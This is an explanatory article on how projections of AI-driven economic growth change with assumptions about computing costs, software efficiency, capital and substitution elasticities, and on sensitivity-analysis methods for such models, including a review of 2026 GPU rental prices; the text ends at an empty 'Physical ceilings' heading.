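# How AI growth projections change with assumptions about computing costs, efficiency and capital

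## What a growth projection based on cheaper computing contains

An AI growth projection is an estimate of how much more an economy will produce, and by when, as artificial intelligence takes over work that people do now. Economists usually measure the result in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Many projections start from the price of computing. AI systems run on chips, and the same money buys more calculation each year. Researchers also keep finding ways to get more useful work out of each calculation. Economists disagree about how much these trends will affect the rest of the economy.

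Projections of AI's effect on growth differ very widely. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) estimates a gain of under 2 percent of US GDP over ten years, or about 0.2 percent a year on top of whatever growth would have happened anyway. Others argue that AI could plausibly push growth in world output above 30 percent a year, which the literature calls explosive growth. At 30 percent a year, the world economy would be almost fourteen times as large after a decade. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho 2025) compares the two positions and finds no sign that they are converging.

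The two sides put different assumptions into models that have much in common, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake. This section begins with what the models share.

### From money to output

The projection starts with companies' spending on chips, chip factories, data centres, and research into better hardware and software. The amount of AI work a budget buys depends on the price of calculation and on software efficiency, which is the amount of useful AI work that one unit of calculation yields relative to a base year. Effective compute is physical calculation multiplied by software efficiency.

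Some invented numbers show how these combine. Suppose that spending on computing rises by half in a year, that the price of a fixed amount of calculation falls by a quarter, and that software efficiency doubles. The new budget buys 1.5 × 1.33 = 2 times as much calculation as the old one, and each calculation does twice the work, so effective compute bought that year is four times what it was. (Chips from earlier years keep running too, so the total stock grows more slowly than purchases do.)

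Effective compute becomes AI labour, the work that AI systems supply. Developers use part of their computing to train a system and part to run it afterwards. These two uses have different effects in *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole chain built by the research organisation Epoch AI. More computing for training widens the range of tasks that AI can do. More computing for running the trained systems supplies more "digital workers" to do those tasks, and can also widen the range somewhat, because some systems solve harder problems when they calculate for longer. A modeller has to track range and quantity separately, because AI may be able to do a task long before there is enough computing to do much of it.

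AI labour then combines with human labour, machines and buildings to produce output. Households consume most of that output and the economy invests the rest. Part of that investment goes into more computing and more research, which starts the chain again.

The gains from a loop like this can shrink or grow with each round. If a 10 percent rise in output pays for computing that adds another 2 percent, and that pays for another 0.4 percent, the gains keep shrinking and add up to about 12.5 percent. If each round adds more than the one before, growth accelerates. Much of the dispute over explosive growth is about which case applies.

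AI labour can set off the accelerating case because investors can buy more of it, unlike human labour. Potlogea and Ho regard this as the main lesson of the literature on explosive growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts US labour force growth at a third of a percent a year. By contrast, the computing capacity of the world's Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, according to figures cited in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a review of the theory.

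### The production function

Economists write the step from inputs to output as a production function, an equation that gives the output for any quantities of the inputs. The most familiar is the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, chips, software) and L is labour. A stands for productivity. The exponent α, a number between zero and one, is capital's weight in output. With A = 1 and α = 0.4, the equation gives these values:

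| Capital (K) | Labour (L) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 132 |
| 300 | 100 | 155 |
| 100 | 200 | 152 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 |

Doubling capital alone raises output by 32 units, but the next 100 units of capital add only 23. Capital has diminishing returns because each extra piece of equipment helps the same workers less. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output.

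That last row is the main reason growth theorists are excited about AI. Investors cannot manufacture people, so an economy that saves and invests accumulates capital faster than its workforce grows and runs into diminishing returns. If AI labour counts towards L on the same terms as human labour, investors can buy both inputs, and the diminishing returns disappear. Trammell and Korinek analyse the extreme case, in which machines replace workers perfectly. Output can then grow exponentially from reinvestment alone, even if technology does not improve.

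Total factor productivity, the A in the equation, is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Statisticians cannot observe it directly, so the US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates its growth as a remainder (*Office of Productivity and Technology*): the growth of output, minus the growth of capital and of labour, each multiplied by its weight. If output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and labour by 0.5 percent, the remainder is 3 − (0.4 × 4) − (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.1 percent. The remainder includes the effects of better management and economies of scale as well as new technology. It excludes some of AI's contribution to growth, because growth from installing more chips is counted as a rise in capital, K.

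The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital. It equals α in competitive markets with constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output), so modellers can take α from the national accounts. Korinek and colleagues start with 60 percent of income going to labour and 40 percent to capital.

A means different things in different papers. In the equation above, it raises the productivity of all inputs. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, it is a stock of ideas that makes only labour more productive, so its growth of 1.67 percent a year corresponds to growth of 1 percent in total factor productivity (0.6 × 1.67). Using 1.67 percent in the equation above would overstate productivity growth by two thirds.

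### Tasks, and how easily one replaces another

The Cobb–Douglas function keeps capital's share of income fixed. This is a serious limitation here, because a projection in which machines take over jobs has to allow income to move from workers to the owners of machines. Many recent models therefore use task-based production, in which output comes from many tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Either a person or a machine performs each task, usually whichever is cheaper. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, and the automation share is the fraction of tasks, weighted by economic value, that AI performs.

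How much this adds to output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. It is the percentage by which the use of one input rises relative to another when its relative price falls by one percent. When the elasticity is below one, the inputs are complements, and the scarce one limits output. A Cobb–Douglas production function assumes an elasticity of exactly one.

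Suppose two tasks of equal weight are each performed 100 times and together yield 100 units of output. If AI then allows the first task to be performed 1,000 times but leaves the second at 100, output rises to 316 with an elasticity of one, but only to 182 with an elasticity of 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use. As AI supplies still more of the first task, output grows without limit in the first case but can never pass 200 in the second. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the scarce tasks weak links, as in a chain. For example, computers can invert matrices (a standard operation on tables of numbers) very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

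The elasticity of substitution between tasks differs from the elasticity between capital and labour. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, a machine can perfectly replace a worker at a given task, while the tasks remain complements to one another. Some papers report a substitution parameter, usually ρ, instead of the elasticity, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). A ρ of −1 therefore means an elasticity of 0.5, and a ρ of zero means an elasticity of one.

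### What the modeller sets and what the model generates

A quantity is exogenous if the modeller sets it from outside the model, and endogenous if the model's equations determine it. The same quantity can be either, depending on the model, and this affects what a test of the projection can show.

Korinek and colleagues' model takes five inputs: the fraction of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it on those tasks, the productivity gain from each use, how often AI replaces a worker rather than helping one, and how many new tasks appear for people. From these it calculates GDP, wages and the return on capital. It treats all capital alike, with no separate category for computing, so the modeller must first decide how a faster fall in chip prices would change the five inputs. *GATE*, by contrast, calculates investment, effective compute and automation within the model, so a change in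 the cost of computing affects almost everything else. Cheaper computing makes investment more attractive, more investment widens automation, and the extra output pays for further investment.

Automation can be endogenous even without any progress in AI. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which robots that can do human work could be built from the start at a fixed cost, but nobody builds them while wages are low. General productivity growth raises wages until robots become cheaper than workers, and the model determines when that happens.

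Many models mix the two approaches. Korinek and colleagues fix the path of automation but let the research budget grow with GDP, so part of technical progress is endogenous. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) go much further in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, where higher output finances more research and progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive.

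Growth projections contain both parameters and structural choices. A parameter is a number in an equation, such as α = 0.4, that a modeller can adjust in small steps. A structural choice determines which equations the model has. One such choice is whether workers who lose their tasks to AI move to other tasks or leave the labour force for good, and *GATE* offers only those two extremes. Another is how to treat physical work. In its summary of *GATE*, Epoch AI (2025) acknowledges that the model lets AI replace people in every task, although in practice many tasks would also need robots. Korinek and colleagues make nearly the opposite choice and confine AI to cognitive work, which is largely why their projection stops at 2030.

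Structural choices are easy to miss in a sensitivity test because there is no number to vary. For example, trying different values of α and the elasticity of substitution doesn't show how adding robots to the model would change the projection. The distinction between structural choices and parameters is sometimes a matter of convenience, however, because setting an elasticity to zero or infinity can switch off a whole mechanism.

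### What "capital leverage" can mean

Discussions of AI and growth sometimes use the term "capital leverage," which has no settled meaning in this literature. It can mean how much output depends on capital, how easily capital can be added, or borrowing, and any one of these can change without the others.

Capital's weight, α, matters because a gain in productivity raises output, and some of the extra output is invested in capital, which raises output again. If capital grows in line with output, a one percent rise in productivity, A, eventually raises output by 1/(1 − α) percent, a result that Trammell and Korinek use for growth rates. The increase is about 1.7 percent with α = 0.4 and 10 percent with α = 0.9, a value that is conceivable if machines do most of the work.

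How easily capital can be added determines how soon any of this can happen. Modellers express this as the capital supply elasticity, the percentage rise in the supply of capital when its rental price (the cost of using it for a year) rises by one percent. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3. An elasticity of zero means the capital stock does not respond to AI, while an infinite elasticity means any amount of capital is available at an unchanged return, as it might be for a small country that can draw on world capital markets.

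Leverage, in the ordinary financial sense, means borrowing. Suppose a company buys $100 million of chips with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of debt at 6 percent interest. If the chips return 10 percent, the company earns $10 million, pays $4.8 million in interest and keeps $5.2 million, a return of 26 percent on its own money. If they return 2 percent, it loses $2.8 million. The chips perform the same calculations however the company paid for them, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves financial capital out of its measure of capital input. Debt can still change how quickly companies build data centres and whether they can keep building after a bad year. Korinek and colleagues exclude financial market disruptions from their model, so none of their scenarios can include a building boom that ends in a wave of defaults.

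## Choosing the outcome and the way to vary the assumptions

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's assumptions and seeing how much its results change. A growth model produces many results for each year, and an assumption that strongly affects one can have no effect on another, so the modeller has to choose the result first. Some methods also require this choice. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), a paper on trust in simulations, notes that the usual way of ranking inputs needs a single number from each path over time, such as its maximum or average.

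### What to measure

The most common outcome is GDP in a fixed year relative to the no-AI path, which is the path output would take in the same model without AI. In the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, US GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent above that path. This measure captures AI's cumulative effect up to that year, so it suits questions about tax revenue or living standards, but it does not show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down.

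For that, the modeller needs the growth rate in the chosen year. In the 32 percent scenario, GDP is growing by 15 percent a year in 2030. A 32 percent gain spread evenly over four years would take only about 7 points of extra growth a year, so much of the gain must come late. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so comparing them in that year would suggest that the assumptions hardly matter.

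A third possible outcome is the date at which growth crosses a threshold, such as the 30 percent a year that defines explosive growth. This is useful for asking how long governments have to prepare. But some runs of the model may never cross the threshold, so they have no date. A run in which growth peaks at 29 percent therefore counts the same as one in which it stays at 3 percent. Averaging the dates of the runs that do cross makes explosive growth look closer than it is, unless the modeller also reports how many runs did not cross.

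Finally, the outcome can be whether growth becomes hyperbolic, meaning that output reaches infinity at a finite date. This can depend on a parameter that has almost no effect on a ten-year projection. Suppose growth starts at 3 percent a year and is proportional to output raised to a small power, ε. If ε is zero, growth stays at 3 percent forever, and output rises by 35 percent in the first ten years. If ε is 0.1, output rises by 36 percent over the same period, but growth is hyperbolic and output becomes infinite after 1/(0.1 × 0.03) = 333 years.

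Varying the parameters of some models cannot show whether growth will turn hyperbolic. Korinek and colleagues point out that their model cannot generate a singularity, and *GATE* leaves out AI's effect on research in general, partly because including it would often produce hyperbolic growth that the model's solution method handles badly. The term "explosive" can also mislead, since Davidson and colleagues use it for growth whose rate keeps rising, whatever that rate is.

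Comparisons of published forecasts often mix these outcomes. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1 and 30 percent to annual growth over a decade, and plots them as paths for US GDP. But some are for world output, and one is for productivity in 47 countries. Part of the gap between the forecasts therefore comes from forecasters measuring different things.

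### Why "abundance" needs replacing

Writers on AI often ask when it will bring abundance, which can mean high output, low prices, plentiful computing or enough for everybody. These may not arrive together, so no model can predict when there will be abundance in general. A modeller has to choose one of the outcomes above instead, even though it will leave out part of what the word means.

GDP is an incomplete measure of living standards. It largely leaves out household production, the work people do for themselves, and Korinek and colleagues assign no value to AI's use there. If someone stops paying an accountant and does the same tax return at home with a free AI system, GDP falls although the person is better off. GDP also counts every new data centre as output in the year it is built, before consumers benefit from it. During an investment boom, consumption is a better guide to living standards,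 and *GATE* reports it separately.

GDP also does not show who receives the income. In the 32 percent scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. If that share would have stayed at 60 percent without AI, workers as a group earn 1.32 × 45/60 = 0.99 times what they would have earned without it. On that arithmetic, the entire gain goes to the owners of capital, so the rise in GDP is a misleading measure of abundance for most households.

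### A timing example

A small formula is enough to show how the methods of sensitivity analysis differ. Suppose that AI labour has to grow to M times its present level before some event can happen, such as AI doing a tenth of all work. If AI labour grows in proportion to effective compute, and if all growth rates stay constant, the wait in years is

T = ln M / (g_spending + g_hardware + g_software)

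Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the three g's are the growth rates of spending on computing, of calculation per dollar and of software efficiency. Each is a log rate, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so growth of 20 percent a year has a log rate of ln 1.20 = 0.182. Log rates can be added to get the combined log rate. Adding ordinary percentages would understate the combined growth, because growth of 20, 37 and 110 percent multiplies up to 245 percent a year (1.20 × 1.37 × 2.10 = 3.45), while the percentages sum to 167.

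With those three rates and M = 1,000, T is 6.91/1.239, or about 5.6 years.

| | Yearly growth | Log rate | Share of the sum | T if this log rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing | 20% | 0.182 | 15% | 6.0 years |
| Calculation per dollar | 37% | 0.315 | 25% | 6.4 years |
| Software efficiency | 110% | 0.742 | 60% | 8.0 years |

Making M ten times as large adds 1.9 years. The 37 and 110 percent figures come from published estimates. (Growth of 37 percent a year in calculation per dollar equals a 27 percent yearly fall in the price of calculation.) The 20 percent figure and the value of M are illustrative, and 20 percent is low by recent standards. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold. This implies that spending has risen by roughly two thirds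 a year. At that pace, T would be about 4.4 years.

Even here, the effect of changing an assumption depends on the outcome chosen. If the modeller asks how much AI labour there will be in five years, instead of when it will reach M, the answer is about 490 times the present level and doesn't depend on M. Halving the software rate cuts that amount by 84 percent, whereas it lengthened the wait to reach M by only 43 percent.

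### Elasticities

An elasticity, in sensitivity analysis, is the percentage change in an outcome when one input rises by one percent. (The elasticity of substitution is a property of the economy and a different thing.) In the timing formula, a one percent rise in one log rate raises the sum by that rate's share of it, and T falls in the same proportion. Each rate's elasticity is therefore its share of the sum, with a minus sign:

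(∂T/∂g_i) × (g_i/T) = −g_i / (g_spending + g_hardware + g_software)

A one percent rise in the software rate shortens the wait by 0.6 percent, and a one percent rise in the hardware rate shortens it by 0.25 percent. Elasticities are quick to calculate, and because they have no units, they can be compared across very different inputs.

Elasticities are accurate only for small changes. An elasticity of −0.6 implies that halving the software rate would lengthen the wait by 30 percent, but the true figure is 43 percent. Elasticities are more misleading for ceilings. *GATE* caps software efficiency at 10,000 times its 2025 level by default. In the timing example, software efficiency has improved only about 63-fold by the time AI labour reaches its target, so the elasticity of T with respect to the cap is exactly zero. But *GATE* allows caps as low as 50, which would delay the target from 5.6 to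 6.0 years. If the target were a millionfold increase, the same cap would delay it from 11 years to 20.

### Equal percentages and realistic ranges

A common way to compare assumptions is to move each one up and down by the same percentage. Moving the hardware rate by 20 percent either way puts T between 5.3 and 5.9 years, while doing the same to M puts T between 5.4 and 5.7 years. On this test, T is more sensitive to the hardware rate than to M.

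The test is unfair because researchers know the hardware rate much better than they know M. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds growth of 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent, or about a quarter either side of the central estimate in log terms. If the realistic range for M is about 32 to 32,000, T lies anywhere from 2.8 to 8.4 years. That spread is about ten times as wide as the one from a 20 percent error in the hardware rate, so the ranking reverses and M matters more.

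A fair test varies each assumption across a range in which the modeller has the same confidence, for instance from its 5th to its 95th percentile. The result is only as good as those ranges. In *GATE*, initial world output ranges from $105 trillion to $115 trillion, while the cap on software efficiency ranges from 50 to 100,000,000, so the cap would very likely matter more. The wide range may well be justified, since *GATE* describes its estimate of the cap as highly speculative, but a high ranking for the cap would partly reflect how little anyone knows about it. Such a ranking is useful for deciding what to research next, but less useful for identifying what a government could change.

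### Changing one assumption at a time

In one-at-a-time analysis, the modeller starts from a baseline, moves one input across its range, and returns it to its baseline value before moving the next. The method takes little computation and is easy to explain, and a plot of the results can reveal thresholds that an elasticity would miss. Nearly all modellers use it. *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* (Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey of modelling papers from 2014 in which only 4% of sensitivity analyses were global, meaning they varied all the inputs together. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) still finds most modellers moving one factor at a time, and calls the result a perfunctory test.

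The weakness is interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Take the earlier economy of two equally weighted tasks, which yields 100 units of output before AI raises the supply of one of them, and suppose that the elasticity of substitution is uncertain. Output comes to:

| | Elasticity of substitution 0.5 | Elasticity of substitution 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the supply of one task | 133 | 141 |
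| AI multiplies it by 1,000 | 200 | 3,162 |

If a modeller takes the top left cell as the baseline, raising only the elasticity gives 141 and raising only the supply of AI gives 200. Neither change looks dramatic, but raising both gives 3,162, a result the modeller would miss by varying one assumption at a time. This is similar to the dispute over explosive growth, because very large quantities of AI labour matter much more if other tasks do not hold output back.

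Varying one input at a time misses more of the possible combinations as a model gains inputs. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* shows this geometrically. If every combination of inputs is a point in a box with the baseline at the centre, one-at-a-time runs all lie inside the largest ball that fits in the box. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that fills 79 percent of a square, but with ten inputs it fills only a quarter of one percent of the box. Saltelli (2016) puts the unexplored part at 99.75 percent. That figure exaggerates the danger for a model whose inputs simply add up, because one-at-a-time results are enough to predict what happens in the corners. Growth models multiply and compound their inputs, so the interesting cases are in the corners, where many inputs are far from the baseline at once.

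### Scenario bundles and threshold searches

A scenario bundle changes many assumptions together to describe a coherent future, as the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios of Korinek and colleagues do. Bundles can include cases where several assumptions take extreme values at once, and they change related assumptions together, such as more capable AI and wider use of it. But comparing two bundles does not show which assumption made their results differ. Korinek and colleagues also assign no probabilities to their scenarios, so the middle one is not a central forecast.

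*GATE* offers preset bundles, including one with parameters at their 5th percentile and another with parameters at their 95th. These are easy to mistake for percentiles of the model's output. The second bundle's result is far more extreme than the 95th percentile of the model's output, because so many inputs are rarely that high together. If just three inputs are independent, the chance that all of them lie above their 95th percentiles is 1 in 8,000.

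A threshold search looks for the value of an input at which the answer changes. For example, it can find how fast hardware would have to improve for AI labour to grow a thousandfold within five years. With the other rates as before, calculation per dollar would have to grow by 58 percent a year, which is within Epoch AI's interval of 36 to 66 percent. A threshold is often more useful than a forecast because readers can judge for themselves whether 58 percent is believable. But the threshold depends on everything else in the model. If the software log rate is half as high, calculation per dollar has to grow by 129 percent a year, far above the interval.

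A search can also find a false threshold. Large models rely on numerical solvers, which sometimes fail, and a failure can look like a sudden jump in growth. When a result looks odd, Epoch AI advises users of its model to change the parameters slightly and check whether the result still appears.

### Random draws

Monte Carlo analysis gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, draws a value for every input at random, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting distribution of outcomes shows, for example, the share of runs in which growth passes 30 percent. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* applies the method to growth between 2025 and 2045. Unlike one-at-a-time analysis, the method samples combinations of inputs across their full ranges. It also yields probabilities, which a set of scenarios does not.

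Those probabilities depend on the input distributions. In the timing example, with the three growth rates held fixed and M between 32 and 32,000, the median wait is 5.6 years if every tenfold step in that range is equally likely, but 7.8 years if every number is equally likely. The wait is longer in the second case because most draws are in the tens of thousands and only 3 percent are below 1,000. A modeller could describe either distribution as "no strong view about M". When an input is uncertain by orders of magnitude, spreading probability evenly over tenfold steps is usually more sensible, but the modeller should state the choice because a histogram of the results doesn't show it.

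### Sobol indices

Monte Carlo runs show how uncertain the outcome is. Sobol indices, which take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide that uncertainty among the inputs. They use the variance, the average squared distance of the outcome from its mean. The first-order index of an input X_j is

S_j = Var(E[Y | X_j]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the outcome. In words: hold X_j at one value, average the outcome over all the other inputs, and do the same for every value that X_j can take. The variance of those averages, divided by the total variance, is S_j. Saltelli and colleagues give it a practical meaning, as the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone found out the true value of X_j.

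If the four cells of the two-task table are equally likely, output averages 137 over the two elasticities when AI doubles the supply of one task, and 1,681 when AI multiplies the supply by 1,000. The variance of these two averages is about 0.60 million. Dividing it by the total variance of about 1.69 million gives the supply of AI an index of 0.35. The same calculation gives the elasticity of substitution an index of 0.33. The remaining 0.32 comes from the interaction between the two inputs, which one-at-a-time analysis missed.

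An input's total index includes every interaction that involves it. Here the total index is 0.67 for the supply of AI and 0.65 for the elasticity of substitution. They sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction between the two inputs. A large gap between an input's first-order and total indices indicates that its effect depends on other assumptions, but *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) points out that the total index does not show which ones. Researchers can also decompose disagreement between people. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) finds that experts differ mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

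Sobol indices are based on variance, which gives great weight to extreme results, so a few runs with enormous output can decide the whole ranking. In the two-task example, using the logarithm of output instead of output raises the index of AI supply from 0.35 to 0.45 and lowers that of the elasticity to 0.29. If some runs turn hyperbolic before the chosen year, output is infinite and the variance does not exist. The modeller then has to use another outcome, such as whether growth has passed 30 percent by that year. Estimating the indices also takes many runs. The design that Saltelli and colleagues start from needs 11,000 runs to estimate total indices for ten inputs with a sample of 1,000, so modellers with slow models often run the analysis on an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model.

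The decomposition also assumes that the inputs are independent, and in growth models they often are not. *GATE* contains an exponent for how strongly research spending speeds up hardware progress (0.14 by default) and a separate constant set so that hardware efficiency initially grows at 27.5 percent a year. Raising the exponent to 0.25 without changing the constant would make the initial growth rate about 450 percent a year, which contradicts the data. Drawing the two independently at random would fill the sample with such cases and make the exponent appear hugely important. The remedy is to draw the exponent and the observed growth rate, then recalculate the constant for every run.

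## Setting the rate at which computing gets cheaper

The timing example assumed that calculation per dollar grows by 37 percent a year. Other published figures for the falling cost of AI range from 27.5 percent a year to tenfold a year, mostly because they measure different things. A modeller who picks the wrong figure can count the same progress twice, or mistake a shortage of chips for a slowdown in technology.

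### Four measures of cheaper computing

Growth models usually need the number of calculations per dollar of chip price. Epoch AI adds up the rated performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides the total by what buyers paid. The 49 percent a year quoted earlier comes from this series, which covers 24 chips from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars.

Calculation per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, which took 79 percent of spending by the last quarter of 2025. The interval of 36 to 66 percent comes from resampling the same twelve quarters, which contain only one big change of generation, so it probably understates the uncertainty about the next fifteen years. A comparison over a longer period gives the estimate some support. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025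 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which also works out at 49 percent a year.

Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, which leaves out speed gained by doing less precise arithmetic. AI developers do benefit from that speed, and Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* found that lower-precision number formats can improve performance tenfold over the older 32-bit format. Counting calculations also leaves out memory and the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit calculation grew 2.6-fold. Calculation per dollar therefore probably understates recent progress in running AI agents.

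Energy per calculation is a second measure. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) gives its estimate in the title, and *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of about 30 percent. Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. If a chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt, electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents an hour, while Nvidia's widely used H100 chip rents for $2 to $3 an hour. Halving the energy per calculation would therefore cut the total cost by about 2 percent. Energy matters more as a limit on how much computing can run. The computing power of newly sold chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so even if efficiency improves 40 percent a year, the electricity needed to run each year's new chips grows about 1.8-fold.

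The price of AI work of a given quality has fallen fastest. AI companies charge by the token (a word or part of a word), and a cheap new system can often match an expensive older one. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which uses price data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, finds that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of five to ten each year. The paper measures the cost of running a whole test, which is a better guide than the price per token because some newer systems use many more tokens per answer.

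Cheaper hardware, better software and competition among sellers all contribute to that fall, and *The Price of Progress* attributes about a factor of three a year to software. Using the whole fall as the hardware rate would therefore be a mistake in any model that also has a software rate. In the timing example, replacing 37 percent growth in calculation per dollar with a fivefold gain, while keeping software growth of 110 percent, would cut the wait from 5.6 to 2.7 years, largely because software gains would be counted twice.

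Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, nevertheless favour a combined price. They treat AI as a single product made up of hardware, software and data, which improve together and are hard to price separately. A combined price suits their model, in which one sector produces AI and another uses it, but a model that multiplies hardware by software efficiency needs a price for hardware alone.

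The last measure, the rental price of a chip-hour, includes the owner's costs and profit as well as the price of the chip. It is the only one of the four that clearly shows what happened in 2026.

### What the 27.5 and 37 percent figures measure

*GATE* takes its starting level of calculations per dollar from the H100, a graphics chip (GPU) that performs about 10^15 calculations a second and costs about $40,000. That is roughly 10^18 calculations per dollar per year. *GATE* sets the initial hardware growth rate at 27.5 percent a year and gives no source beside the figure. The rate probably comes from older trends for GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI. The *2023 Impact Report* gives a doubling time for calculations per dollar of 2.5 years for GPUs in general and 2.1 years for those built for machine learning. Doubling every 2.5 years is a continuous growth rate of ln 2/2.5 = 0.277,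 or 27.7 percent a year, very close to *GATE*'s figure.

*GATE*'s equations use continuous time, so a rate of 27.5 percent compounds to 31.7 percent over a year (e^0.275 = 1.317). Comparing 27.5 percent directly with 37 percent therefore exaggerates the gap between the two inputs.

Davidson and colleagues take their 37 percent from Epoch AI data, probably an older series. That series follows leading data-centre chips at their release prices, adjusts for inflation and includes each chip's share of the server's cost. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, October 2024) put the rate at about 30 percent a year. The newer estimate of 49 percent leaves out servers, gives more weight to the chips that sell best and starts only in 2023. The rise from 30 to 49 percent therefore reflects changes in method as well as faster progress.

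If this reading is right, *GATE*'s rate covers GPUs of all kinds, including those for computer graphics, while the 37 percent rate covers the chips that AI companies buy and so suits an AI projection better. The choice of rate hardly matters for a short projection, since the wait in the timing example is 5.9 years at 27.5 percent, 5.6 years at 37 percent and 5.2 years at 49 percent. By 2040, however, a dollar buys ten times as much calculation at the 49 percent rate as at the 27.5 percent rate.

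### Whether the decline held in 2026

Epoch AI's series of purchase prices stops at the end of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. Even a longer series would miss part of any price rise, because Epoch AI gives almost every chip one price for its whole life. An exception is the H100, whose assumed price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025.

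Rental price data do extend into 2026, when AI demand made memory chips scarce. Rents had been falling before then. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, reports H100 rents of $2.85 to $3.50 an hour in December 2025, down from a peak of $8 in late 2024. The peak can't have been a typical price, because an index he also cites was only $3.06 in September 2024.

GPU rents started rising in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes "surge pricing" in the rental market. Digital Citizen, a technology site, reports market rates for two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. The investor Tunguz follows the B200's spot price, the price for immediate rental. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks the prices that 75 providers post.

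| Chips | Source | Earlier rent per hour | Later rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Silicon Data index, in Crosley | $3.06 (September 2024) | $2.36 (June 2025) |
| H100 | Digital Citizen | just under $2 (January 2026) | nearly $3 (later in 2026) |
| B200 | Digital Citizen | just under $5 (January 2026) | $5.50–5.80 (later in 2026) |
| B200, spot | Ornn index, in Tunguz | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (six weeks later) |
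| Released 2024 or later, median | Sarı | $2.12 (October 2024) | $5.45 (November 2026) |
| Released 2020–2023, median | Sarı | $1.35 (October 2024) | $1.60 (November 2026) |
| Older, median | Sarı | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) |

The sources report different rent levels, so rents can only be compared reliably within a row, and even some of those comparisons are imperfect. For example, the group of newest chips includes the B300, which was not on the market in October 2024, so part of that group's rise comes from a change in which chips providers offer.

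Computing became more expensive for renters during 2026. An H100 performs the same number of calculations per hour at any price, so the rise in its hourly rent from $2 to $3 made each calculation 50 percent more expensive. Moving to newer chips would not have avoided the increase. Switching from a $2 H100 to a $5.65 B200 would have saved money only if the B200 did more than 2.8 times as much work, but its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic is a little over twice the H100's.

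Whether a projection should lower its hardware rate in response depends on why rents rose. In a competitive market, the yearly rent just covers the cost of owning the chip, which Bontadini and colleagues derive from a standard formula:

rent = P × (i + δ − ΔP/P)

The yearly rent on a chip is P × (i + δ − ΔP/P), where P is the purchase price, i is the return the owner requires, δ is the yearly depreciation rate and ΔP/P is the expected yearly change in the purchase price. Suppose a chip costs $26,000, the owner requires a 10 percent return, depreciation is 30 percent (*GATE*'s figure for computing hardware) and chip prices fall by 7 percent a year. The rent is then $26,000 × (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.07) = $12,220 a year, or about $1.39 an hour if the chip is always in use. This excludes the cost of electricity, staff and the rest of the server.

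If the required return, the rate of depreciation and the rate at which chip prices fall all stay constant, rents fall exactly as fast as purchase prices and are a good proxy for them. In a shortage, customers bid up the rent, so it no longer tracks the purchase price. An extra dollar an hour raises the owner's yearly return by about 34 percent of the purchase price. Such returns attract investment, but *GATE* cites a sample of 635 construction projects in which new chip factories took 1.6 to 2.2 years to start production, depending on the region. A shortage can therefore hold back the supply of computing for several years even if chip designs keep improving at the same rate.

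*GATE* includes a separate cost for expanding the stock of chips quickly, and a chip shortage should be represented there. Lowering the model's rate of hardware progress as well would count the shortage twice. A simpler model without such a cost could assume no progress in 2026, which delays the whole path by a year. At 37 percent annual growth, this makes calculation per dollar 27 percent lower in every later year than it would have been.

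### Physical ceilings

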